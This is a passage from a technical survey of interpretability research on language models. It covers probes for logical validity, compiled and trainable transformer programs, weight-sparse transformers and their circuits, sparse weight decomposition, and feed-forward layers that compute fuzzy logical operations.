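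Changing the order of the answer options made no difference. Negating the question, which reversed every right answer, lowered the model's accuracy to 38%. Its few "no" answers were mostly for invalid conclusions, where "yes" had become correct. So a little information about validity reached the output, but it pushed the answers in the wrong direction.

Part of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusions, because negated sentences tend to look less plausible. A stricter test used invalid conclusions that contained the same words as valid ones but with their roles swapped. Without the premises, a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one with probability 0.592, where guessing would give 0.5. With the premises, the probability was 0.915, so the model encodes something about how the premises and conclusion are related.

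Larger models usually answer much better than this. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models judged about 81–91% of arguments correctly without writing any steps. The plausibility of the content still influenced all ten models in that study. Writing out a chain of thought reduced this influence and raised every model's accuracy above 89%. Larger models still show a gap between their internal signals and their answers. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* reports that, in models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the match between queries and keys in selected heads predicted validity up to 14% better than the models' own output probabilities.

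A probe for validity may also detect something other than validity. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes on cases where the model correctly judged whether reasoning was valid. The probes' accuracy fell below 50% on invalid reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and adding such cases to the training data raised it only to about chance. As the model evaluated one such case, the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. The correct final answer seems to have overridden whatever the model had encoded about the steps.

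Models also differ in whether they use what a probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to the broader category it belongs to. Probes could read these relations in all four models tested. Changing the vectors along the same directions had a fairly strong effect on the predicted words in two Llama models, but often a weak one in Qwen3 14B.

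Conversely, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes experiments by Nadaf in which function vectors changed the output as intended, although the logit lens, the tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to find the answer in the model's vectors. This happened in five of the 72 combinations of task and model tested.

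## Transformers that can be converted into programs

Researchers who trace a circuit in a language model such as Gemma have no known correct answer to check it against. They can have one if they write a program first and turn it into a transformer. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language for this whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Other researchers have since done the reverse, training transformers that can be converted into programs.

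### Compiling a program into weights

A RASP program works on sequences that have one entry for each token. It starts with the tokens and their positions, counted from 0. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Two other operations, select and aggregate, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares every query with every key and records the matches in a grid of ones and zeros. Aggregate averages the values at the matching positions. If a query matches the first two positions and the values are 10, 20 and 30, the result is 15.

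Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer without normalisation. Their main example computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x".

| Line of the program | What it becomes | Result for the input x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | the first feed-forward layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
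| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | the queries and keys of the second attention layer | each position matches itself and all earlier ones |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | the values of the same attention layer | 1, ½, ⅓, ½ |

The residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. In the attention layer, matching positions get a score of 1 and all others get 0, and the compiler multiplies these scores by 100. At the token "c", the softmax therefore divides almost all its weight equally among x, a and c. Only one of these has `is_x` = 1, so the head writes ⅓. A special token at the start of every sequence has a score of 50, so it receives attention only when nothing else matches.

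Some logical operations, such as "or", generally do not fit into a single attention head. To select positions that satisfy two conditions at once, the compiler could add the two sets of scores, so that positions satisfying both get the highest score, 2. For "or", positions that satisfy only one condition should also be selected, but they score 1, and the sharpened softmax gives them almost no weight when another position scores 2. Lindner and colleagues proved that, for almost any pair of conditions, no other choice of weights avoids this. A programmer can avoid the problem by combining the variables beforehand, but two variables with ten values each then need 100 dimensions.

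Compiled models are mainly useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can compare a method's output with the program. In the example above, a linear probe for "this token is x" would succeed before the first layer, because the input already contains that information. The program shows that the network computes `is_x` only later, so the probe's success does not show where the computation happens. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used Tracr to evaluate a method that finds circuits automatically. Pan and colleagues later built their SAT solver with a similar compiler, PARAT.

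Lindner and colleagues regard such tests as a minimum requirement, because compiled models are unrealistically tidy. To make the models more realistic, they trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model in the example worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. It seems to have stored each number's target position as a single quantity instead of a category. After such a change, the program no longer describes exactly how the model works.

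### A network programmed to fill in templates

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a different language to program a transformer that picks up a pattern from a single example. The pattern can be a rule of logic. If the example turns "x implies y" into "y or not x", the network should turn "(u and v) implies z" into "z or not (u and v)". The paper's main case uses meaningless symbols. The example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", and the network must turn "F G V J K L" into "J K L V F G".

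The PSL language consists of rules, each with a condition and an action. Every token position holds named variables, including its symbol, its region of the prompt, and its field (its part in the template). Two compilers in sequence turn each rule into an attention layer. Matching queries to keys tests the condition, and the value vector writes the action's new values into the variables. The network has no feed-forward layers because it only has to copy symbols, not transform them.

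The first rules parse the prompt. "B C" and "D E" appear in both halves of the example, so they are fields whose content can change, and V is a fixed separator between them. By the same pattern, "F G" is the first field of the new string and "J K L" is the second. The network then writes its answer one symbol at a time:

- After J, the second field is unfinished. The network finds J in the new string and copies the symbol that follows it, K, as an induction head would.
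- After L, the field is complete. The network looks at the example's answer to see which field comes after the second one, finds the separator, and writes V.
- After V, the same lookup returns the first field, so the network goes to the start of that field in the new string and writes F.

Smolensky and colleagues know what every connection contributes because they designed the network themselves. They also proved that PSL can express any computable function. But their templates can't repeat a symbol within a region or contain other templates. They don't claim that training would produce this mechanism.

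Their own training experiments suggest it often does not. A small GPT-style transformer trained on about 280,000 prompts completed 99.97% of new prompts of the same kind. When the fields contained seven symbols, more than in any training example, accuracy fell to 69%, and with seven fields it fell to 22%. Accuracy was 0.7% with symbols the network had seen only in simple copying exercises. This failure on unfamiliar symbols resembles the one Lazić and colleagues found with new proposition names.

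### Training a transformer that prints as Python

With Tracr and PSL, a person writes the program, whereas in *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) obtained it by training. They restricted a transformer so that every possible setting of its attention and feed-forward layers corresponds to a readable program.

The first restriction gives each variable its own slice of the residual stream. The slice holds a 1 at the variable's current value and zeros elsewhere. Each attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its output into a new slice, so no component's output overwrites or blends with another's.

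The second restriction is on attention. Each query value matches exactly one key value, and the head attends to exactly one position. If several positions match, the head takes the nearest, and if none match, it takes the first token of the sequence. Separate numerical heads count matches. A feed-forward layer reads two variables and outputs a third, so it is a lookup table, with 64 entries if the two input variables have eight values each.

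Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, so Friedman and colleagues trained a softened version. For each choice, such as which variable a head reads, the network learns a score for every option. During training it samples weights for the options as

softmax((scores + noise)/τ)

where the noise is random and τ is a temperature that falls from 3 to 0.01. Suppose two options have scores of 1 and 0.5 after the noise. At the start, their weights are about 0.54 and 0.46, so the head reads a blend of both and training can push it towards either. At the end, the weights are practically 1 and 0. The researchers then fix the most probable option for every choice and print the result as Python.

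The printed code computes exactly what the final network computes. However, the last step is an ordinary linear classifier, which chooses the output by adding up real-valued weights for each variable's value, so a reader needs those weights as well as the code.

### A learned program, line by line

Friedman and colleagues' simplest task uses sequences of alternating letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a". The network must output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier in the sequence, here 1, or "unknown" if the letter is new. The network has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. The final vector has 40 numbers, ten each for the token, its position, the first head's output and the second head's output.

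| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The first head uses position as both query and key. Its code is a list of cases, such as "if the query is at position 3, attend to position 2", and it copies the token it finds there. The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key. Its code also lists cases, such as "if the token is a, look for an a". At position 7 the token is "a", and the first head wrote an "a" at position 2, so the second head attends there and copies the token, 1. This is an induction head, and readers can see it in the code without having to infer it from attention patterns. When "b" appears for the first time, at position 3, no earlier position matches, so the second head attends to the start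 token instead, which the classifier can translate into "unknown".

The learned program was correct on every test sequence, but one of its rules looks like a bug. At position 9, the first head copies the start token instead of the token at position 8. The rule is harmless because sequences have at most ten tokens, so no later position could use that output.

### From eight tokens to sixteen

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to demonstrate RASP. The sequences had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five tasks and 98.4% on a sixth. On the seventh, listing the distinct tokens in order of frequency, they got 75.7% right.

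Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks. The exceptions involved counting, where the built-in numerical heads may have helped. Both kinds of network got worse when the researchers raised the maximum length and the number of different tokens from 8 to 16, but the programs declined much more. In the hardest setting, the gap was over 50 percentage points.

On text tasks, the programs performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. In labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that ignores context. The program used the preceding word to tell places from organisations, so "at" or "In" made a place more likely. The text classification results are weaker evidence. For example, the program classified 77.9% of movie reviews correctly,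 but a method that only counts words reached 77.8%.

### Richer attention in Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) makes three changes to this design. The first affects how the model's choices become discrete during training. As the temperature falls, the method gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can give unlikely options a probability of zero.

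Second, they let a head rank its possible matches. Friedman and colleagues had considered ranking but left it out because each query value would need an ordering of all key values instead of a single match. In the adaptive version, a small network measures how uncertain the one-to-one match is and shifts weight towards the ranking when uncertainty is high. The third change adds information about position to the numerical heads.

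The table gives accuracy in percent. Lai-Dang and colleagues retrained the original design themselves, so it has two columns.

| Task | Original, Friedman and colleagues | Original, retrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| Count each token | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 |
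| Order tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 |

The largest gain, 25 points on the third task, is doubtful because Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.40% on that task with the original design. The gain of about 4 points in ordering tokens by frequency holds against both versions.

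The adaptive programs also had fewer active rules on all these tasks, for example 894 instead of 1,334 for ordering by frequency. In a question classification task, the number of active rules dropped from 5,520 to 827, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But the number of rules gives little idea of how hard each one is to follow, and a rule that blends a match with a ranking is harder to follow than a plain match.

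### Formulas instead of lookup tables

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, in which each variable is a single number instead of a category. An attention head copies one number from one position. Each small feed-forward unit usually reads two numbers and outputs one, and the final output is a weighted sum of the variables.

The researchers have to work out what the parts of these networks do before they can write them as code. For each attention head, they check whether it always looks back a fixed number of positions or always picks the largest or smallest value among recent ones. The heads that did neither had no effect on the answer. For each feed-forward unit, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the unit's inputs and outputs. They then trace the calculation back from the output to the input and write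 it as Python.

One task is to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, which is the logical operation "exclusive or". With x as the current bit and y as the previous one, the extracted program computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

where the last term combines two heads that both copy the previous bit. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is about 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.01. Algebra software reduces the program to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

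Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers, including running totals, bit operations and simple physics simulations. The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20. On the other four, they scored 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for checking brackets, 0.67 for dividing a binary number by three, and 0.02 for simulating motion in a magnetic field. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, solved binary addition but also failed on the remaining three. The Discrete Transformer also produced close approximations on five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillation, which MIPS cannot handle.

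Because the researchers fit the formulas to the network's behaviour, the code could differ from the network, but the failures suggest that it matches closely. On division by three, the program's root-mean-square error was 0.469, the same as the network's in training (the square root of its mean squared error, 0.220). On the magnetic field task, both errors were about 10.6. The programs therefore seem to fail because the networks hadn't learned the tasks, although errors of the same size don't prove that a program and its network agree on every input.

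### When training misses a program that exists

One objection to all these designs is that discrete choices become harder to train as tasks grow. Friedman and colleagues accept this, but they think the main problem is the search rather than the restricted architecture, because for many of the tasks they could write a perfect program that training failed to find.

They examined this using the task of reversing a sequence of up to 16 tokens. A network with two layers and one head per layer can do it in three steps. The first head finds the position of the end marker, a feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from it, and the second head fetches the token at the resulting position. Training from random settings reached only 23–24% accuracy. The researchers then set parts of this solution by hand and let training find the rest, running each case three times.

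| Left for training to find, besides the feed-forward weights and the classifier | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Which variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| What the first head matches | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Which variables the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| What the second head matches | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Which variables the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

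Training could find the right arithmetic but usually not the right attention patterns. The parts of an attention pattern depend on each other, so reading the right variables helps little if the head matches the wrong values. Similarly, BERT could express a solution to SimpleLogic that it did not learn in training.

The later designs have only partly closed this gap. In sequence reversal, the adaptive programs' accuracy fell from 99.99% to 83.11% when the maximum length rose from 8 to 16, and to 59.35% when the number of different tokens also rose to 16. Their new training method did not always help. On ordering tokens by frequency, it lowered accuracy from 76.44% to 73.61% when it was the only change, but raised it from 78.62% to 80.80% when added to the other two changes. Much of the improvement therefore came from the more flexible attention.

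Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature more slowly helps. When they trained an oversized network on one of their physics simulations, lowering the temperature over 100 epochs instead of 25 reduced the mean squared error from about 0.004 to less than one millionth. But their networks have at most a few layers. Their feed-forward units also take only a small number of inputs, so a computation that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

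### Is a long program easier to understand than a circuit?

Friedman and colleagues' printed programs are long, even after automatic pruning. The best program for sorting eight tokens has 635 lines and the one for checking a single type of bracket has 892, including some shared library code. Weiss and colleagues had solved sorting with two layers and one attention head.

Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program, with about 300 lines and more than 99% accuracy. One of its heads looks for a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and for a 4 from later positions. If the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score of 1 for the first places of the output. The classifier adds this to similar evidence from other heads. No step in the program compares two numbers to see which is smaller, partly because the one-to-one matching makes "less than" hard to express. When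 the researchers allowed a query to match several values, accuracy stayed about the same and the programs became harder to understand.

They reply that a reader can still follow any single answer by stepping through the code with an ordinary debugger. For complex tasks, they suggest treating the program as a collection of separate readable functions instead of one algorithm. This works well for some parts. In the program that checks strings with two types of bracket, one head copies the previous token, and a lookup table writes the value 13 when a closing bracket of the wrong type directly follows an opening bracket. A head in the next layer looks for 13 and passes it on to later positions, where it marks the string as invalid. But they concede that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

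A program has an advantage over the circuits in Mistral and Gemma because it covers the whole computation and a reader can run it on any input. But a program that sums hundreds of hints is still hard to grasp. A readable program has to be short, and the Discrete Transformer offers some evidence that short programs are possible even when the network is larger than the task requires. An oversized network produced 78 lines for adding the last two numbers, mostly because several heads did the same thing. A small penalty on the output weights during training reduced this to 22 lines, and similar penalties shortened the program for "exclusive or" from 85 lines to 42.

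Short programs also make hidden assumptions easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues' program for a running total adds the latest total to the number nine positions earlier. This works only because every training sequence contained exactly ten inputs. With a different number of inputs, the program would add the wrong number.

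## Language models trained with most weights at zero

Friedman and colleagues made their networks readable by letting each component read only one or two variables, but the networks did much worse than ordinary transformers on harder tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They kept the usual language model architecture but forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

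### Why few connections might give cleaner features

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. The researchers trained them on Python code generated by other OpenAI models. After every training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. All weights could be nonzero at first, but the share kept shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The method doesn't depend on how far apart two neurons are, unlike the distance-based penalties in some modular designs.

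Each number in the residual stream is a channel. In a dense network, every neuron can read all the channels, so a concept can easily occupy a direction across many of them. Sparse weights discourage this, because a neuron needs ten connections to use a concept spread across ten channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel. The zeros also rule out interference weights, the unwanted connections between unrelated features that come with superposition. Gao calls this the method's big advantage in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but adds that "it comes at a terrible cost", because the models are so expensive to train.

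Bricken and colleagues' explanation of why neurons have several meanings assumed that neurons are scarce. Gao and colleagues can make them less scarce by adding neurons without adding nonzero weights. Adding neurons also helps when the limit is on how many can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, of which only eight can be active at a time. They had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to pick out other text that activates it. The language model was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, 66.7% for those of a dense model of the same width, and 60.5% for those of a narrower dense model that predicted text as well as the sparse one.

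### Cutting a circuit out of the model

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. Each such part consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel, or one number in an attention head's query, key or value. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

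The search gives every node a switch and trains the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text (mean ablation), so it carries no information about the current prompt. The researchers usually accepted the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

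Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. Circuit size was measured mainly by the number of edges, and a sparse model has few edges anywhere, so part of this reduction may be automatic. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found such an effect after removing 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained image classifier. The circuits then had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes.

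However, removing weights after training is different from training with few weights. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on short English stories and counted nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Sparse training therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes in circuits as well as the number of edges, though not on every task.

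### Closing a string

The tidiest circuit chooses the right closing quotation mark, much like the circuits Somani verified. The model should write `")` after `print("hello there` and `')` after `print('hello there`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| First neuron, in the first feed-forward layer | writes a positive number for either kind of opening quote (the "quote detector") |
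| Second neuron, in the same layer | writes a positive number for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote (the "quote type") |
| Query and key of a later attention head | the query is constant and the key is the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening quote |
| Value of the same head | copies the quote type to the last position, where it decides the output |

Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and the other three tokens each get 0. The softmax then puts about 99% of the attention on the quote. If the quote type is 1, the head writes 0.99 at the last position, and the model closes the string with a double quote. If it is −1, the head writes −0.99, and the model uses a single quote.

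The components in the table have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on ordinary training text, where some but not all kept exactly the same meaning.

Two tests support the circuits that the search found. When the researchers switched off every node outside a circuit, the model could still do the task, so the circuit is sufficient. When they switched off only the circuit, performance fell severely, so the circuit is also necessary. Somani's model, by contrast, had another route to the answer.

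The researchers acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which also requires a discarded node's value to be replaceable with any other value it normally takes. Their circuits do not fully pass that stricter test.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Every opening bracket activates a "bracket detector". An attention head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens, so it averages the detector's activation over the text and writes the result into a channel that represents nesting depth. A second head, in layer 4, uses this number as its query and writes a signal for a double bracket only if the number is large enough.

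If k of a list's n tokens are opening brackets, the average is k/n. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one in ten gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction. On long nested lists, the full model wrote a single bracket instead of a double one. The researchers could also make it write a double bracket after a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the weakness does not come from sparse training.

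This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with 1,217 more. They also merged some parts that seemed redundant. They chose three circuits to interpret by hand because those looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Lookups in code instead of derivations

The third circuit comes closest to logical reasoning. If a program contains `current = set()` and later uses `current`, the model should continue with `.add`. If the variable began as an empty string, it should continue with `+=`. One attention head copies the name `current` to the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to locate `set()` and copies the type to the last position. This is the same two-step lookup as in an induction head, and it resembles applying one rule with one premise.

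None of the 20 tasks requires the model to draw a conclusion from given facts and rules. Most test simple code patterns, such as whether a line that begins with `while` should end in a colon. The later studies of weight-sparse models used similar code tasks, along with tasks involving pronouns, names and comparisons of numbers. They show that sparse weights can make simple lookups and counts easier to read, but nobody in this line of work has tested a derivation that chains several rules, like those the tree network performs. Such a test would be informative because each extra step needs more components, and the circuits already became harder to isolate on the more complex of these tasks.

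### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori also found that the search can assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't have. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "when mia was at the park" with "she". One attention head finds the name and copies information about its gender. In the circuit, the same head had no queries or keys, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only values that are large on names and close to zero on all other words.

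In a second experiment, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a rule that the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model solves a task the way the circuit does.

The last experiment used sentences with two names, where the pronoun must match the first, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used to search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. This rule fails when both people have the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun in 81% of such cases. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many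 of the resulting circuits used this rule.

Part of the problem is that switching off nodes makes the vectors shorter, so normalisation scales up the few remaining nodes. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger and generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation but may have made them less faithful. The criticism concerns the search and leaves open whether sparse training produces readable models, but it does weaken the evidence for the 16-fold figure, which depends on the same kind of search. One commenter on the post proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to turn back on, so that a circuit would pass only if it worked whichever of them were on.

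### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without searching for circuits. They asked whether a short description of a weight is enough to predict where in a text it affects the model's output.

They first remove the weight and record the positions where the predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, each of which returns true or false for every position. Two checks then compare a description with the weight's actual effect:

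recovery = 1 − (L_inside − L)/(L_removed − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_outside − L)/(L_removed − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, and L_removed is its loss without the weight. L_inside is its loss with the weight kept only where the description holds, and L_outside is its loss with the weight kept only where the description does not hold. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where the description holds leaves the loss 0.00004 above normal, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the description does not hold leaves the loss 0.00038 above normal, the inverse is 0.05.

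A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%. The description must also hold at no more than half of all positions, because a description that is always true would pass both checks without explaining anything. For one weight in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the description "the token is `import` or `from`" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

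The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column shows the strictest test, in which a weight had to pass reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
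| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two Drori models, which have the same kind of architecture and training text. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a clear role that a short Python function can't easily express. Most successful descriptions concern a single token or its neighbours, and none keeps track of a state such as "inside an open string". This is a serious limit for logical reasoning, because a weight that matters only once the network has derived some intermediate fact would probably fail the test. The tests show only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

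### The cost of the zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up these blocks. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its dedicated matrix hardware but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The researchers think some of the inefficiency can be fixed, but they expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

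If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved its predictions and also made its circuits smaller.

Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit and the cost of training as open problems. Gao's team hopes to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger dense models.

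### Bridges to a dense model

They also tried to connect a sparse model directly to a dense one, using bridges placed before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge is a pair of small functions that convert vectors between the two models, one in each direction. The dense model already exists, and the sparse model and the bridges are trained together to predict text, to convert each model's vectors accurately into the other's, and to keep the dense model's output the same when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

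A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. On text with a double quote, they set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its value for a single quote. The translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of writing a single quote. On code ending in `return True`, they set a channel to its value for `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

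The dense model therefore uses information that corresponds to these two channels. The experiments do not establish that it computes this information the same way the sparse model does. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

### Splitting the weights of a trained model

Bridges still require a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on a trained model and approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

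W ≈ AB

This puts a new set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Column i of A holds the connections through which unit i reads, and row i of B holds those through which it writes. A unit with ten connections on each side uses only 20 weights but contributes to 100 entries of W, which is why two sparse matrices can imitate a dense one. The method takes vectors h from sample text and minimises the average of

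‖hW − hAB‖²

under a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. It adjusts A while B stays fixed, then B while A stays fixed, and repeats.

The researchers tested the method on single matrices in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared it with transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using rarely active features. When both imitated equally accurately, the new method needed less than 1% as much text, and its circuits had fewer connections. Exact factorisations of W into dense matrices needed more connections, so the advantage depends on A and B being sparse.

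They then replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small with decomposed versions. Small errors added up over the layers, giving a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero weights further lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the sparse model used 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, which involved repeated names and the documentation of Python functions, removing the decomposed model's circuits hurt its performance, but removing the sparse model's circuits barely hurt its performance or even improved it.

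However, this comparison leaves out the most readable sparse models. The model that Yan and colleagues trained kept about 32% of its weights and had no limit on activity, while the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues kept about 0.1% of their weights and limited activity.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another method that starts from a trained model. Additional training makes the model's attention sparse while keeping the original pretraining loss, and the computation for a task then concentrates in fewer heads and connections.

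The new units in a decomposed matrix do not always have a clear meaning. Yan and colleagues examined six high-ranking units from a circuit that compares numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. They replaced only one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether the errors would stay manageable if they replaced every matrix.

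## Language models whose layers compute logical operations

To read a neuron in a sparse model, a researcher has to work out which inputs matter and how the neuron combines them. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) fixed before training how each unit combines its inputs, and let training choose the inputs. Each unit computes "A and B" or "A and not B", where A and B are learned conditions. Two later papers extended the design to attention and used it to trace and edit predictions. Many of the learned conditions have no obvious name, though, which limits how readable the units are.

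### "And" and "and not" as arithmetic

An ordinary feed-forward neuron passes a weighted sum through GELU, a smooth version of max(0, x). Oskin replaces some of these neurons with pairs of units that share two operands:

A = σ(W_a x) and B = σ(W_b x)

Here x is the vector entering the layer, W_a and W_b are learned matrices, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A and B can then represent the degree to which two conditions hold. One unit of the pair computes A·B ("A and B"), the other computes A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"), and ordinary output weights add both results to the residual stream.

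If the two weighted sums are 2 and −1, A is 0.88 and B is 0.27, so "A and B" is 0.24 and "A and not B" is 0.64. If the second sum rises to 3, B becomes 0.95, "A and B" rises to 0.84, and "A and not B" falls to 0.04. When A and B are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give the usual truth tables. If A stood for "wet" and B for "cold", A·B would apply rule 2 of the winter-day puzzle.

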